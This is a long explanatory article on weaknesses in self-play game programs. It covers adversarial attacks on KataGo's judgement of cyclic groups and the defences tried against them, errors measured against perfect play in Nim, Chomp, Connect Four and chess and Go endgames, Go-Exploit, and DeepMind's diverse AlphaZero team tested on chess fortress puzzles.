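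In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. At move 206 it began offering pairs of stones, and at first this did no harm. The offer at move 344 revived a dead group, and another at move 366 decided the game.

KataGo's input identifies the superko rule in force and marks the moves it forbids, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't vary with the rule. His best guess is that the network has generalized too far. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the right move, and the same shape appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless.

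More search is a good defence because KataGo needs to look only two or three moves ahead to find the problem. The adversary's win rate drops sharply above about 1,000 visits. Pelrine could make the attack work against KataGo without search but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The attack requires KataGo to search the area enough to choose the move but not enough to find what follows, and he could not control that balance precisely. A loop is easier to exploit at high visits because the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

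### New loops after a second repair

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Against the network released that May, the retrained cyclic adversary's win rate dropped from 65 to 3 percent at 4,096 visits. The gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary, which beat the May network by building larger, oblong loops. It won 56 percent of games even when KataGo had 65,536 visits per move. This last stage of training took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. That is less than 1 percent of the computation used to train the network, or 9 percent including the adversary's earlier training. The adversary was still improving, but the researchers stopped because games against deep searches required so much computation.

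The larger loops were also easier for a person to use. Pelrine beat the December network on his third attempt, with KataGo at 4,096 visits. He made the loop large and gave his surrounding groups many liberties, so KataGo had to detect the threat early to survive.

The second repair stopped both attacks within three months, which is good evidence that seeded games can fix a blind spot once people have examples of it. But KataGo apparently learned more about particular kinds of loop than about loops in general. A novice who understands why the original loop was in danger can apply the same idea to a larger one.

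### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu had to wait for someone to find each new attack. The second defence automated this by alternating between training KataGo and training the adversary, in the hope that KataGo would eventually have no weaknesses left.

The researchers started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they first trained KataGo until its results stopped improving, with 82 percent of its games against itself and 18 percent against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. Then they froze KataGo and trained the adversary to beat it. They repeated this process nine times.

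Although 18 percent of the games were against the adversary, about 90 percent of KataGo's new training data still came from self-play. KataGo learns from both sides' moves in self-play, but only from its own moves against the adversary. The split was a compromise, because in preliminary experiments, reducing the self-play share of the data to 80 percent or less often made KataGo much weaker, while raising it to 95 percent or more slowed its progress against the adversary.

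KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of games against each adversary at 256 visits, though it rarely reached 100 percent. It also kept beating the earlier adversaries, perhaps because their games remained in its training data. The defense made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network won 66 percent of games against the final defended version.

The ninth adversary came after the last round of defence. It won 42 percent of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Training it and every earlier adversary took 26 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

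All nine adversaries attacked loops. One put a very large group inside the loop, others a small one, and two used ko fights there. The ninth settled on a small diamond. A person who knows how to beat one adversary can beat them all, but KataGo needed new training for each variation.

The ninth adversary also won 36 percent of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played during training. That network had learned about loops from seeded positions, while the network the adversary was trained to beat had learned about them from games against adversaries. The two defences evidently left some of the same weaknesses.

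Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had taken no part in the nine rounds. One won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, using less than 5 percent of KataGo's computation. It leaves many of its own stones in atari (with one liberty left) and gets KataGo to build a loop containing bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones facing each other across a one-space gap. If the opponent plays at one point in the gap, the other player can connect at the other point, so the shape is normally secure. When the adversary threatens to split a joint, KataGo connects it, fills its own last liberty, and loses the whole loop, although it could have captured one of the stones in atari instead.

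More search was an effective defence against this adversary. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports that the adversary's win rate fell to 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The second fresh adversary, which begins each game by passing several times, won 91 percent of its games at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096.

The fresh adversaries used 600 visits, slightly more than KataGo's 512, but the extra search doesn't fully explain their wins. With only 64 visits, the first still won more than half its games and the second did as well as it had with 600.

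| Program under attack | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | – | 97% | – |
| Seeded games, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| Seeded games, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | – | 65% | 27% |
| Seeded games, May 2024 | Larger loops | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
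| Nine rounds | Fresh, with bamboo joints | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine rounds | Fresh, with early passes | 91% | 5% | – |

The defended programs did better than the undefended one at 4,096 visits, but an adversary's failure there is weak evidence of safety. The ninth adversary also trained only against searches of up to 512 visits, yet its attack worked at 65,536. Progress in training is erratic too. Three of the earlier adversaries did poorly against the versions of KataGo they were training to beat, but the ninth later beat those versions. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked against deep searches.

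Finding attacks also took much more compute than training KataGo to stop them. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries trained for 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times KataGo's 282. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program robust, but developers would need a way to produce them with less compute.

### A Go program with a different network

The third defence replaced the convolutional part of KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a design first popular for recognizing images. Wu had suggested that convolutional networks misjudge loops because they pass information from stone to stone and count the same liberties repeatedly. The transformer divides the board, with a border added to make its size even, into 100 patches of 2 by 2 points. In every layer, each patch can receive information directly from every other patch, so in principle the network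 doesn't need to follow a loop one stone at a time.

The researchers trained this program from scratch on its own games, using a method similar to KataGo's. They estimate that it plays just below the level of the strongest human player in history at 32,768 visits, and slightly above that level at 65,536. It ranked as high as ninth on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

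The transformer program's only loss was to Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, who opened with the flying dagger. The program made several mistakes and fell behind. Its training had not included the positions that had repaired this weakness in KataGo, so the loss is useful evidence about seeded games. Li agreed to avoid the opening in their second game, and the program won. One game is a small sample, and the program was generally weaker than KataGo, but ordinary self-play with a new kind of network seems to have reproduced an old weakness.

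It did the same with loops. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits without training against the new program. After 409 GPU-days of such training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack.

The error is especially clear in a position the researchers built on an 11 by 11 board. It contains a loop, and Black should win. With 512 visits, the program estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent. Swapping one stone to break the loop reduced the estimate to 1.7 percent, which was about right. With 2,048 visits, the program also evaluated the original position correctly.

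The blind spot therefore does not require a convolutional network, though using one may make the problem worse. When the researchers trained a convolutional program with the same method, it became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower level of play than the transformer did. Both programs became more vulnerable as they became stronger.

A much deeper transformer might do better, since this one had only 16 layers, but Tseng and colleagues doubt that a modest increase in depth would be enough. The adversary still beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, where following a loop should be easier. The new program also kept KataGo's input features, output layers and training method, so it changed only one of several things that AlphaZero-like programs share.

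*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a hybrid network that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, which should help with both ladders and loops. Against four KataGo networks, the hybrid design raised the win rate on the full board from 53.6 to 60.9 percent. The hybrid also handled a set of Wang and colleagues' cyclic positions better than a convolutional network of similar size, but it still misjudged some.

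This is encouraging evidence that architecture affects how badly a program misjudges loops, but a fixed set of positions is an easier test than a new adversary. The vision transformer would have seemed almost immune if it had been judged only by its games against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues note that the hybrid learned from existing games instead of generating its own, so the result does not show whether it would learn about loops through self-play.

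### Whether an identical opponent is the cause

Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the sole cause and suggest that self-play may be responsible. A program that only faces opponents with the same strength and reasoning as its own may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that works well enough against itself. If they are right, training with different opponents should help.

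One of their less prominent experiments supports this. They started an adversary as a copy of KataGo and trained it against a fixed KataGo. Its win rate didn't improve in 50 million training steps, by which point other adversaries had made clear progress. Starting with KataGo's judgement seems to have made KataGo's blind spots harder to find, even for a program trained only to beat it. But this was a single run, and it might have succeeded with more training.

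The seeded games are evidence against the strongest version of the explanation, because they changed the positions KataGo trained on but not its opponent. Both sides still used one network and presumably misjudged the loops in the same way at first, yet KataGo learned to beat the original adversary. When a game starts with a loop already on the board, one side may capture it without planning to, and the result then corrects the network's estimate. For those loops, KataGo needed the right positions more than a different opponent.

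The nine rounds of attack and defence changed the opponent instead. In nearly a fifth of its games, KataGo played a program with a very different strength and style, but it remained vulnerable to new loops, so this kind of variety was clearly not enough. But each adversary repeated much the same trick in every game, so playing nine of them in succession is a poor test of what KataGo could learn from a broad population of opponents.

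The researchers began training the transformer with a small network and twice replaced it with a larger one. Each replacement started with random parameters and learned from the smaller networks' recorded games before playing any of its own. Its vulnerability to the cyclic attack rose quickly during this stage, so the recorded games were enough to pass on the blind spot. Developers who train a network on another program's games run the same risk.

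Wu puts more weight on the data. In his view, cyclic fights are too rare in self-play and too varied for the network to learn them all. A loop can be large or small, solid or loosely connected, with a large eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided, the loop may be racing a group outside it for liberties, and any of these fights may involve ko. Other capturing races are just as varied, and some remain difficult for professionals after a lifetime of study, but self-play produces far more of them. Too little of what the network learns from those races carries over to loops.

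KataGo's public training run has generated about 350,000 games a week on average, so the 0.08 percent that are seeded come to about 280 a week. As a rough illustration, if loops differ in six ways, with three possibilities for each, there are 3⁶ = 729 kinds. If the collection covered them evenly, each would appear in a seeded game about once every two and a half weeks. A collection based on known attacks covers them very unevenly. An adversary needs to find only one kind that KataGo still misjudges, and then has little incentive to search for others.

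The two explanations are compatible, since playing an identical opponent may be one reason dangerous loops are so rare in the data, but they have different implications for training with varied opponents. If Wu is right, training KataGo with Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo would help very little, because those programs share the blind spot. KataGo would need opponents that create and attack many kinds of loops.

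Wu's explanation fits the results better. Training on the right positions repaired known weaknesses without a change of opponent, while training against a series of new opponents did not produce a general understanding of loops. His explanation also fits the gift attack, where KataGo had apparently learned a rule that was correct in nearly every game and missed the rare exception. A more decisive experiment would train one program against a varied population from the normal opening position and another only against itself, starting from thousands of automatically generated loops, and then test both against new adversaries.

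Tseng and colleagues also propose methods that train a population of strategies or aim directly at an equilibrium. Another suggestion is to let a program keep learning during an attack, so that the adversary no longer has a fixed target.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed considerably since then. In July 2026, KataGo's training website announced the first official release to support transformers and described the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. The main training run began switching its self-play to them at the end of August. By mid-September the run's strongest reliably rated network was a transformer, although the developers suspected that training problems were still holding these networks back.

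The earlier experiment gives little reason to expect that the new architecture alone will remove the cyclic weakness. But the new networks may resist the known attacks much better than the experimental transformer, because they can draw on a training run of more than 106 million games, some of which started from cyclic positions.

The site's ratings can't show whether the gap has closed, because they come from games between KataGo's own networks, which may all share the weakness. In April 2026 the training run began using a large network from an independent contributor and the company ZhiziGo to generate self-play games, along with the extra data used to train that network. This adds variety, but the new network is closely related to the existing ones.

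Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an edited podcast interview, still lists circular groups among the areas where Go programs struggle. To find out how much the newest networks have improved, someone would have to train an adversary against one of them. The last successful attempt needed 293 GPU-days of additional training, so the test could take little compute compared with training KataGo.

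## Solved games and endgames: errors measured against perfect play

An adversary can reveal a blind spot, but it can't show how many others a program has. Computers can work out perfect play in some small games and in the late stages of chess and Go, so researchers can count a program's errors there by comparing its moves with perfect play.

Two of the programs that researchers have tested this way, Leela Chess Zero and KataGo, are superhuman. The programs below that play Nim, Chomp, Connect Four and 9 by 9 Go are small test systems. Their errors are evidence about how programs learn from self-play, but a superhuman program won't necessarily make the same ones.

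### Nim

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The exclusive-or of the pile sizes determines who wins under perfect play. In binary, it has a 1 in each column where the pile sizes have an odd number of 1s, and a 0 in the others. If it is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise that player can win by making it zero with every move.

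| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| First pile | 3 = 011 | 1 = 001 |
| Second pile | 4 = 100 | 4 = 100 |
| Third pile | 5 = 101 | 5 = 101 |
| Exclusive-or | 010 | 000 |

Here the first player takes two counters from the pile of three. Any reply changes exactly one pile, so the result is no longer zero, and the first player can make it zero again. This continues until the first player takes the last counter.

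Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, then checked how often its value network correctly identified the winning player.

| Piles | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

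With seven piles, the value network was no better than chance, and the policy network was barely better than random at finding winning moves. The usual signs of progress were misleading, since the training loss fell and the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off.

Zhou and Riis blame the difficulty of learning parity, or whether a count is odd or even. If part of a Nim position is covered, the rest may give no indication of who is winning. In chess or Go, most of the board usually gives a good indication, so a network can learn gradually from partial patterns.

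They tested this explanation with five piles. In one experiment, they replaced the networks with lookup tables that had a separate entry for every position. The policy table reached about 80 percent accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. In another, they restricted each player to certain piles. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, which requires no parity calculation, and the program learned it within ten rounds.

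These experiments support the explanation for the policy network, but less convincingly for the value network, because the lookup table was no better at identifying the winner. The tables could have stored every answer exactly, yet they were also wrong about a fifth of the time, so some of the errors probably came from self-play itself.

More search did not always help. With piles of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest pile. The policy network gave a 97.4 percent probability to taking eight. After more than 4 million simulations, the search had visited the winning move only about nine times.

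The low probability only partly explains this. The search gave each of the four moves the policy network rated most probable at most a 12.5 percent chance of winning, so a good evaluation of the winning move should have led the search to visit it more often. The value network presumably misjudged that move too. In a six-pile position where the policy network gave the wrong move a lower probability, the search found the winning move, though it needed tens of thousands of simulations.

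### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis call a program a champion if it gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. They call it an expert if it also finds the best move in every other legal position. A champion doesn't have to be an expert if it can steer the game away from positions it would misplay.

On a Nim board with one pile of two counters and 100 piles of one, the first player can win by taking the whole pile of two. This leaves an even number of single counters, and each later turn removes exactly one. A program that memorizes this opening move wins every game it starts from this board. An expert would also have to tell whether the number of single counters is odd or even in any position.

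A champion has zero exploitability but may still have many blind spots. Despite its rating, KataGo is not a champion in this sense, because the cyclic adversary beats it from the normal opening position. Zhou and Riis track progress toward champion play by rating each version against earlier ones, which is a much weaker test.

The distinction matters when developers judge whether training on human positions or against new opponents reduces blind spots, because such training may bring a program closer to expert play without improving its results from the normal starting position.

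### Chomp and Connect Four

In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular grid, along with every remaining square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, a July 2026 study, compared small AlphaZero programs with exact solvers for Chomp and Connect Four. It also tested a version trained with an auxiliary loss, an extra term that rewards the policy network for giving a high probability to the solver's best moves.

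The results below are the share of moves that matched the solver's, in 60 self-play games per setting and in 34 to 56 randomly generated positions.

| Game | Standard, full games | With auxiliary loss, full games | Standard, random positions | With auxiliary loss, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 100% | 40.0% | 82.9% |
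| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 58.9% | 76.8% |

Standard AlphaZero made at least one mistake in every full game. On both Chomp boards, its opening move was always a mistake. In Connect Four, its first mistake came around the second move on average, and the auxiliary loss delayed this to about the sixth. The Connect Four solver scores faster wins and slower losses higher, so some of these mistakes may not have changed the result.

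Standard AlphaZero matched the solver in sample games on square Chomp boards, where the first player can win with a simple strategy. The first player leaves only the top row and left column, then copies each of the opponent's moves from one to the other. Giving the network the last few positions as well as the current one, a remedy proposed for Nim, did not help on the rectangular boards.

The 10 by 11 board illustrates the gap between champion and expert play. With the auxiliary loss, the program made no mistakes in 60 games but chose wrongly in 6 of 35 random positions. It played all 60 games against itself, so an opponent that played differently might still have beaten it.

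The auxiliary loss left the network's design and the search unchanged. The Chomp network could therefore represent much better play than self-play had taught it. Developers can't use this remedy for full games of chess or Go, because no solver exists for them. Human moves could provide a similar signal, but only in positions that people play better than the program.

### Leela Chess Zero in solved endgames

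Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Researchers can check its endgame play against a tablebase, a database that gives the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

The endgame paper tested two of Leela's networks, an early one and a strong one, with 400 simulations per move. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) treats that number as enough for superhuman play. Haque (2021), the master's thesis behind the endgame paper, also gives the number of mistakes with larger searches. The totals below cover about 20.6 million positions from six kinds of four-piece endgame.

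| Simulations per move | Mistakes, early network | Mistakes, strong network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061,880 | 47,581 |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 |

With 400 search simulations, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions and none in the three-piece endgames. Training mattered more than search, since the strong network made fewer mistakes without any search than the early network made with 1,600 simulations.

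Without search, the strong network's mistakes were concentrated in rare kinds of position. Haque and colleagues grouped positions by the number of moves to checkmate and found that smaller groups generally had higher error rates, even when checkmate was close. In endgames with a queen against a rook, only about 3.5 percent of positions are draws. The network chose a losing move in 2 percent of those draws, but gave up the win in only 0.15 percent of winning positions.

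This fits Wu's explanation of the cyclic weakness, that a network misjudges positions it rarely encounters. But Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, and those counts may not match how often each kind of position appeared in Leela's training games. With 400 simulations, the relationship disappeared, and all the remaining mistakes were in positions far from checkmate.

A small search sometimes made the choice worse. In one position, the policy network slightly favored a winning pawn move, but the value network rated a drawing king move higher. Searches of up to 1,600 simulations therefore chose the king move, and the program settled on the winning move only after about 2,700. In another position, it chose a drawing move until about 12,000 simulations.

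Zhou and Riis give a harder example from a game between Leela and the chess program Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela did not find the mate after more than a million simulations. They note that a conventional chess search would normally find such a checkmate almost instantly. Stockfish's search works differently from Leela's and should miss different tactics, so Stockfish is a promising source of training games for Leela.

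The Leela project already trains some networks on games that other Leela networks played. According to Haque, these networks are stronger than the ones trained by self-play and represent the project in tournaments. Haque tested only self-play networks, so the results don't show whether training on another network's games also reduces endgame mistakes.

### KataGo against an exact solver

Go has no tablebase for the full board, but a solver can exactly solve some endgames in which safe stones divide the remaining fights into separate areas. It calculates the value of each area and combines these values to find the best move, even when the solution is more than 60 moves long.

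*Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on 22 problems from a book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White moves first in each and wins by half a point with perfect play. A strong KataGo network found a winning move in 58.2 percent of the problems without search and 73.6 percent with 100 visits.

KataGo did better in easier positions that the solver had reached by playing similar problems perfectly. With 100 visits, it chose a winning move in 98.3 percent of them. But when it played such positions out against the solver, with 500 visits per move, it kept the win only 90.8 percent of the time. One mistake can lose a half-point lead, and a player who is right 98 percent of the time has only about a 90 percent chance of getting five difficult decisions right in a row.

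When one move clearly gains the most locally, the solver also identifies it. In one group of easier endgames, KataGo with 100 visits always chose a winning move but chose the locally best one only 73.8 percent of the time. Missing the locally best move doesn't change the result as long as KataGo still wins, but it suggests that the network has not learned the exact values that the hardest problems depend on.

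Husna and Müller increased the search from 100 to 102,400 visits. A much weaker network's success rate generally rose with more search, but the strong network's rate rose at first and then began to fall. In one problem with four winning moves, KataGo chose a winning move after a small search but switched to a losing one after a larger search. It had given both winning and losing moves high chances of winning, so the extra visits did little to distinguish them.

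In another problem, KataGo never found the only winning move. After about 25,600 visits, almost all further visits went to a losing move. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at below 40 percent for every move, although the position was winning.

The Go problems often contain long corridors, narrow areas where several moves are worth almost the same. KataGo often chooses a simple capture that is worth slightly less than the best move. Deep search eventually corrected the Leela mistakes that Haque and colleagues examined, probably because it could reach a clear result. In the Go problems, more of the search ends at positions where it still relies on the value network. Husna and Müller add that some five-piece chess endgames are also far too hard for Leela, even with its strongest network and a deep search.

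The test is severe, because the problems are few and composed to be difficult, and a half-point error would rarely matter in an ordinary game. It is still good evidence that KataGo's strength does not depend on exact knowledge of endgames. People can solve these problems with a method from mathematics, but ordinary human games probably contain too few examples to teach it to a network.

### Errors in the 7 by 7 opening book

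KataGo has also helped analyze Go on a 7 by 7 board, where near-perfect play may be within reach. An opening book stores analyzed positions in a tree, and an algorithm adds more positions to it. KataGo Opening Books' *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a line that KataGo misjudges in ordinary analysis.

In this line, Black makes a move that is correct under Japanese rules but a mistake under Chinese rules. White lets one group die and turns the whole left side into a seki, or standoff. Under Chinese rules White's eyes in the seki count as points, and Black wins by seven points instead of the expected nine. With fair compensation for moving second, White wins. KataGo's evaluation did not reflect the danger, but expanding the book revealed this error and several others.

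The correction came from further analysis along the line, without human games or another program. But the book does not prove perfect play, and its creators say KataGo may still be missing something. If an error persists in every position the book adds, it could remain in the book.

Human analysts also had a blind spot on this board. For decades, they agreed in published analyses that Black should win by nine points under Japanese rules. In 2020, analysis with KataGo found a cut by White that probably reduces this to eight. An earlier program had found the important moves in 2011, but it played the follow-up imperfectly and nobody recognized their significance. A program trained on the human solutions would have learned to overlook the cut too.

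### Go-Exploit: new positions without a new player

Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit starts some of its self-play training games from an archive of earlier positions, which adds variety without adding another player.

Trudeau and Bowling tested archives of positions from self-play games and archives of positions that the search examined, including many that no game reached. The second kind seems more useful against blind spots, because the search may look briefly at an unusual move and reject it for a bad reason. Starting a game from the position after that move makes it possible to play out what follows.

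Researchers compared four versions of Go-Exploit with standard AlphaZero, using 30 training runs of each. The versions differed in the kind of archive they used and in how it replaced old positions.

| Measure | Connect Four | 9 by 9 Go |
|---|---|---|
| Go-Exploit's win rate against AlphaZero after training | 59–64% | 64–67% |
| AlphaZero's value error | 0.196 | 0.293 |
| Go-Exploit's value error | 0.151–0.170 | 0.214–0.241 |

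The value error is the average squared difference between the network's estimate and the game's result. Trudeau and Bowling measured it in games from the normal opening position, and Go-Exploit had a smaller error than AlphaZero even though AlphaZero had specialized in such games. Archives of searched positions worked better in Connect Four, while archives of played positions may have been slightly better in Go.

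In 9 by 9 Go, Go-Exploit mainly learned faster. A third of the way through training, it won 75 to 80 percent of games against AlphaZero. Its lead later shrank, and both reached similar final results against a fixed reference program. In Connect Four, Go-Exploit also did better than AlphaZero with KataGo's method of varying starting positions, which improved AlphaZero only slightly.

A larger number of completed games may have contributed to these gains, along with the greater variety of positions. Games that start partway through are shorter, so Go-Exploit completed about twice as many for the same amount of training data, and each game gives the value network one independent result to learn from.

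The experiments show faster learning and a stronger program, but they don't measure blind spots. Even the smaller value error is measured only against the results of the network's own games. The archive contains only positions that the program has played or considered, so a large cyclic group in Go might almost never enter it, whereas a person can supply one directly.

Connect Four would allow a more direct test, since a solver could count Go-Exploit's mistakes in positions outside its archive. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* used such a solver but did not include Go-Exploit in its comparison.

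## Chess: a team of different AlphaZero players

Tablebases can settle only chess positions with a few pieces left. In some positions with many more pieces, a person can still prove the result by argument. Many of the known examples are fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break through, even with extra material. Strong chess programs often misjudge them. Researchers at DeepMind used fortresses and other hard puzzles to test whether some of ten different AlphaZero players would solve positions that others missed.

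### Penrose's position

In 2017 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose challenged the public with a position designed to defeat chess programs but not people. Doggers writes in *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* that Penrose hoped to learn how human thinking differs from a computer's. White moves first. In the table, letters label the columns from White's left, and numbers label the rows from White's side.

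| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| King | e2 | a6 |
| Queen | – | a5 |
| Rooks | – | a4, b5 |
| Bishops | – | e5, f4, g3 |
| Pawns | a2, b3, c4, c6 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

With the usual values of 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop and 1 for a pawn, Black is 29 points ahead, but the position is a draw.

Black's queen and rooks have no moves because Black's own pieces surround them. The king's only free neighboring square is b7, which White's pawn on c6 guards. Each black pawn has a piece directly in front of it. Only the three bishops can move, and they are all on dark squares, which a bishop can never leave.

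White's pawns are all on light squares, so the bishops can't capture them. White's king also starts on a light square, where the bishops can't attack it, and it can always step diagonally to another one. White therefore never has to move a pawn. After 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, either player can claim a draw.

ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) explains that White can still lose by capturing a rook or advancing the c6 pawn, because either move lets Black's other pieces out. White can't force a win either. Penrose notes, in a comment reproduced in Futility Closet's *Black and White 256* (2020), that Black can keep the bishops together so that the white king can't capture them.

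Chess programs scored the position as an easy win for Black. In ChessBase's tests, Fritz 13 put Black ahead by 31.7 pawns and Houdini 5 by 24.9, and Doggers reports a lead of 28 from Stockfish 8 after five minutes. These scores are close to the material count of 29, so the programs were giving nearly full value to pieces that can't move.

Searching deeper doesn't help much, because the bishops have many moves, none of which changes anything. When ChessBase's Frederic Friedel removed two of the bishops, Fritz found the draw in seconds, but removing only one was not enough.

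Friedel expects a program playing White to hold the draw anyway, since it has little reason to do anything but move its king. A program may therefore misjudge Penrose's position without ever playing a wrong move. Friedel prefers a study he published in 1992, in which White can draw only by giving up even more material. He writes that programs choose the wrong plan in that study and lose.

### Training on the puzzles themselves

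Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, first examined why such positions are hard for AlphaZero. They assembled a Penrose set of 53 positions, including fortresses and variations on Penrose's designs, and had the program evaluate each position as a win, draw or loss. In a Challenge set of 15 puzzles, it had to find a correct sequence of moves.

A lightly trained AlphaZero with 1 million simulations per position solved 3.6 percent of the Penrose set and 11.8 percent of the Challenge set. The researchers trained another version that started half of its self-play games from the puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions. This version solved 96.2 percent of the Penrose set and 76.5 percent of the Challenge set. Adding more random exploration and later positions from the same puzzles raised the Challenge figure to 94.1 percent.

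This is the same remedy as KataGo's seeded games, and it has the same limit. When the researchers trained AlphaZero on 36 randomly chosen Penrose positions, it solved 88.2 percent of the other 17, which were mostly variations of positions it had practised. When they instead held out Penrose's original position and all its variations, it solved only two of 17, or 11.8 percent.

Fifteen of those 17 positions are draws, so a program that called every position a draw would have solved 88 percent of them. AlphaZero had learned about particular fortresses but not that locked positions are usually drawn.

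### Ten players in one network

Training on puzzles helps only if someone has already found them. Zahavy and colleagues therefore built a team of AlphaZero players, called AZ_db, and kept the puzzles out of its training. They hoped that players with different experience would fail on different positions.

One neural network plays all ten members. Its input contains the board and ten extra planes, each the size of the board. To play as member 3, for example, the program fills that member's plane with ones and the other nine with zeros. The members share all the network's parameters, but training can make it respond differently for each member.

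A reward for unusual positions pushes the members apart. For each member *i*, the program keeps a long list of averages, ψ^*i*, which records how often each kind of piece stands on each square in that member's games. It also includes castling rights. The program finds the teammate *j* whose list is most similar, and calls the distance between the two lists *d*. The member's diversity reward for reaching a position is then

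$$r_d^i = \left(1 - \left(\frac{d}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\,\phi \cdot (\psi^i - \psi^j)$$

Here φ is the same kind of list for the single position the member has just reached, with a 1 wherever a piece stands, and ℓ₀ is the distance the researchers want between neighbors.

Suppose a member has a bishop on g2 in 30 percent of its positions and its closest teammate does in 10 percent, a difference of 0.2. If *d* is half of ℓ₀, this difference is multiplied by a factor of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, so a bishop on g2 adds 0.175 to the reward, and the member learns to put its bishop there even more often. The factor is zero when *d* equals ℓ₀. When *d* is 1.5 times ℓ₀, the factor is about −2.4, so the reward favors playing more like the teammate.

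The formula is the slope of an objective that, for each member, equals

$$\tfrac{1}{2}d^2 - \frac{d^5}{5\,\ell_0^3}$$

This expression is largest when *d* equals ℓ₀, so a member gains nothing by becoming still stranger. The result of the game also remains part of what each member maximizes:

$$r^i = \lambda_i\, r_e + (1 - \lambda_i)\, r_d^i$$

The term *r_e* is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Member 0 has a λ of 1, so it only tries to win, while the other nine share a lower value. Together, λ and ℓ₀ keep the team's play strong, although they don't guarantee a minimum strength.

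The search also uses the diversity reward. An additional network output predicts future diversity reward, and the search combines this prediction with the ordinary value estimate using the same weights. Two team members may therefore choose different moves even if their ordinary value estimates are the same.

This kind of diversity is only indirectly related to blind spots. The reward measures where pieces stand, not how the members judge positions, so two members could put their bishops on different squares in every game and still misjudge the same fortress.

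### The matchmaker

A matchmaker chooses each member's opponents. The version in the main experiments comes from a method called Policy-Space Response Oracles. For member 4, for example, it calculates a mixture of members 0 to 4 that none of the five could beat on average, then draws an opponent from that mixture. Training uses only member 4's side of the game, because learning from both sides could cancel the differences between the two players. Member 0 plays itself.

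The researchers compared six matchmakers, including pure self-play, opponents drawn at random, and a form of fictitious play. No matchmaker was clearly better on the puzzles. They suggest this may be because chess is largely transitive, so choosing opponents carefully helps little. The opponents may also have been too similar, because one network played all of them.

The members developed different styles. One often moved its g pawn and put a bishop on g2, and another castled late. But in 3,233 standard openings, the ten members together chose an average of only 2.45 different moves per position when each used 400 simulations, the number used in training. With 100,000 simulations they agreed more often, and the average fell to 1.65.

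### The puzzle results

For comparison, the researchers trained a single AlphaZero on the same number of games as the team, and they tested both on five puzzle sets. The Strategic Test Suite (STS) contains positions that require long-term planning. The Lichess puzzles come from a chess website and are ones that Stockfish 15 failed to solve with a short search. Chess enthusiasts collected the Hard Talkchess puzzles over the years because these puzzles had defeated various programs.

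The results below are percentages solved, with 100 million simulations for each AlphaZero player and 20 minutes per move for Stockfish.

| Puzzle set | Puzzles | AlphaZero | Member 0 | Member chosen by the system | Any member | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS | 1,088 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Lichess | 560 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Hard Talkchess | 200 | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
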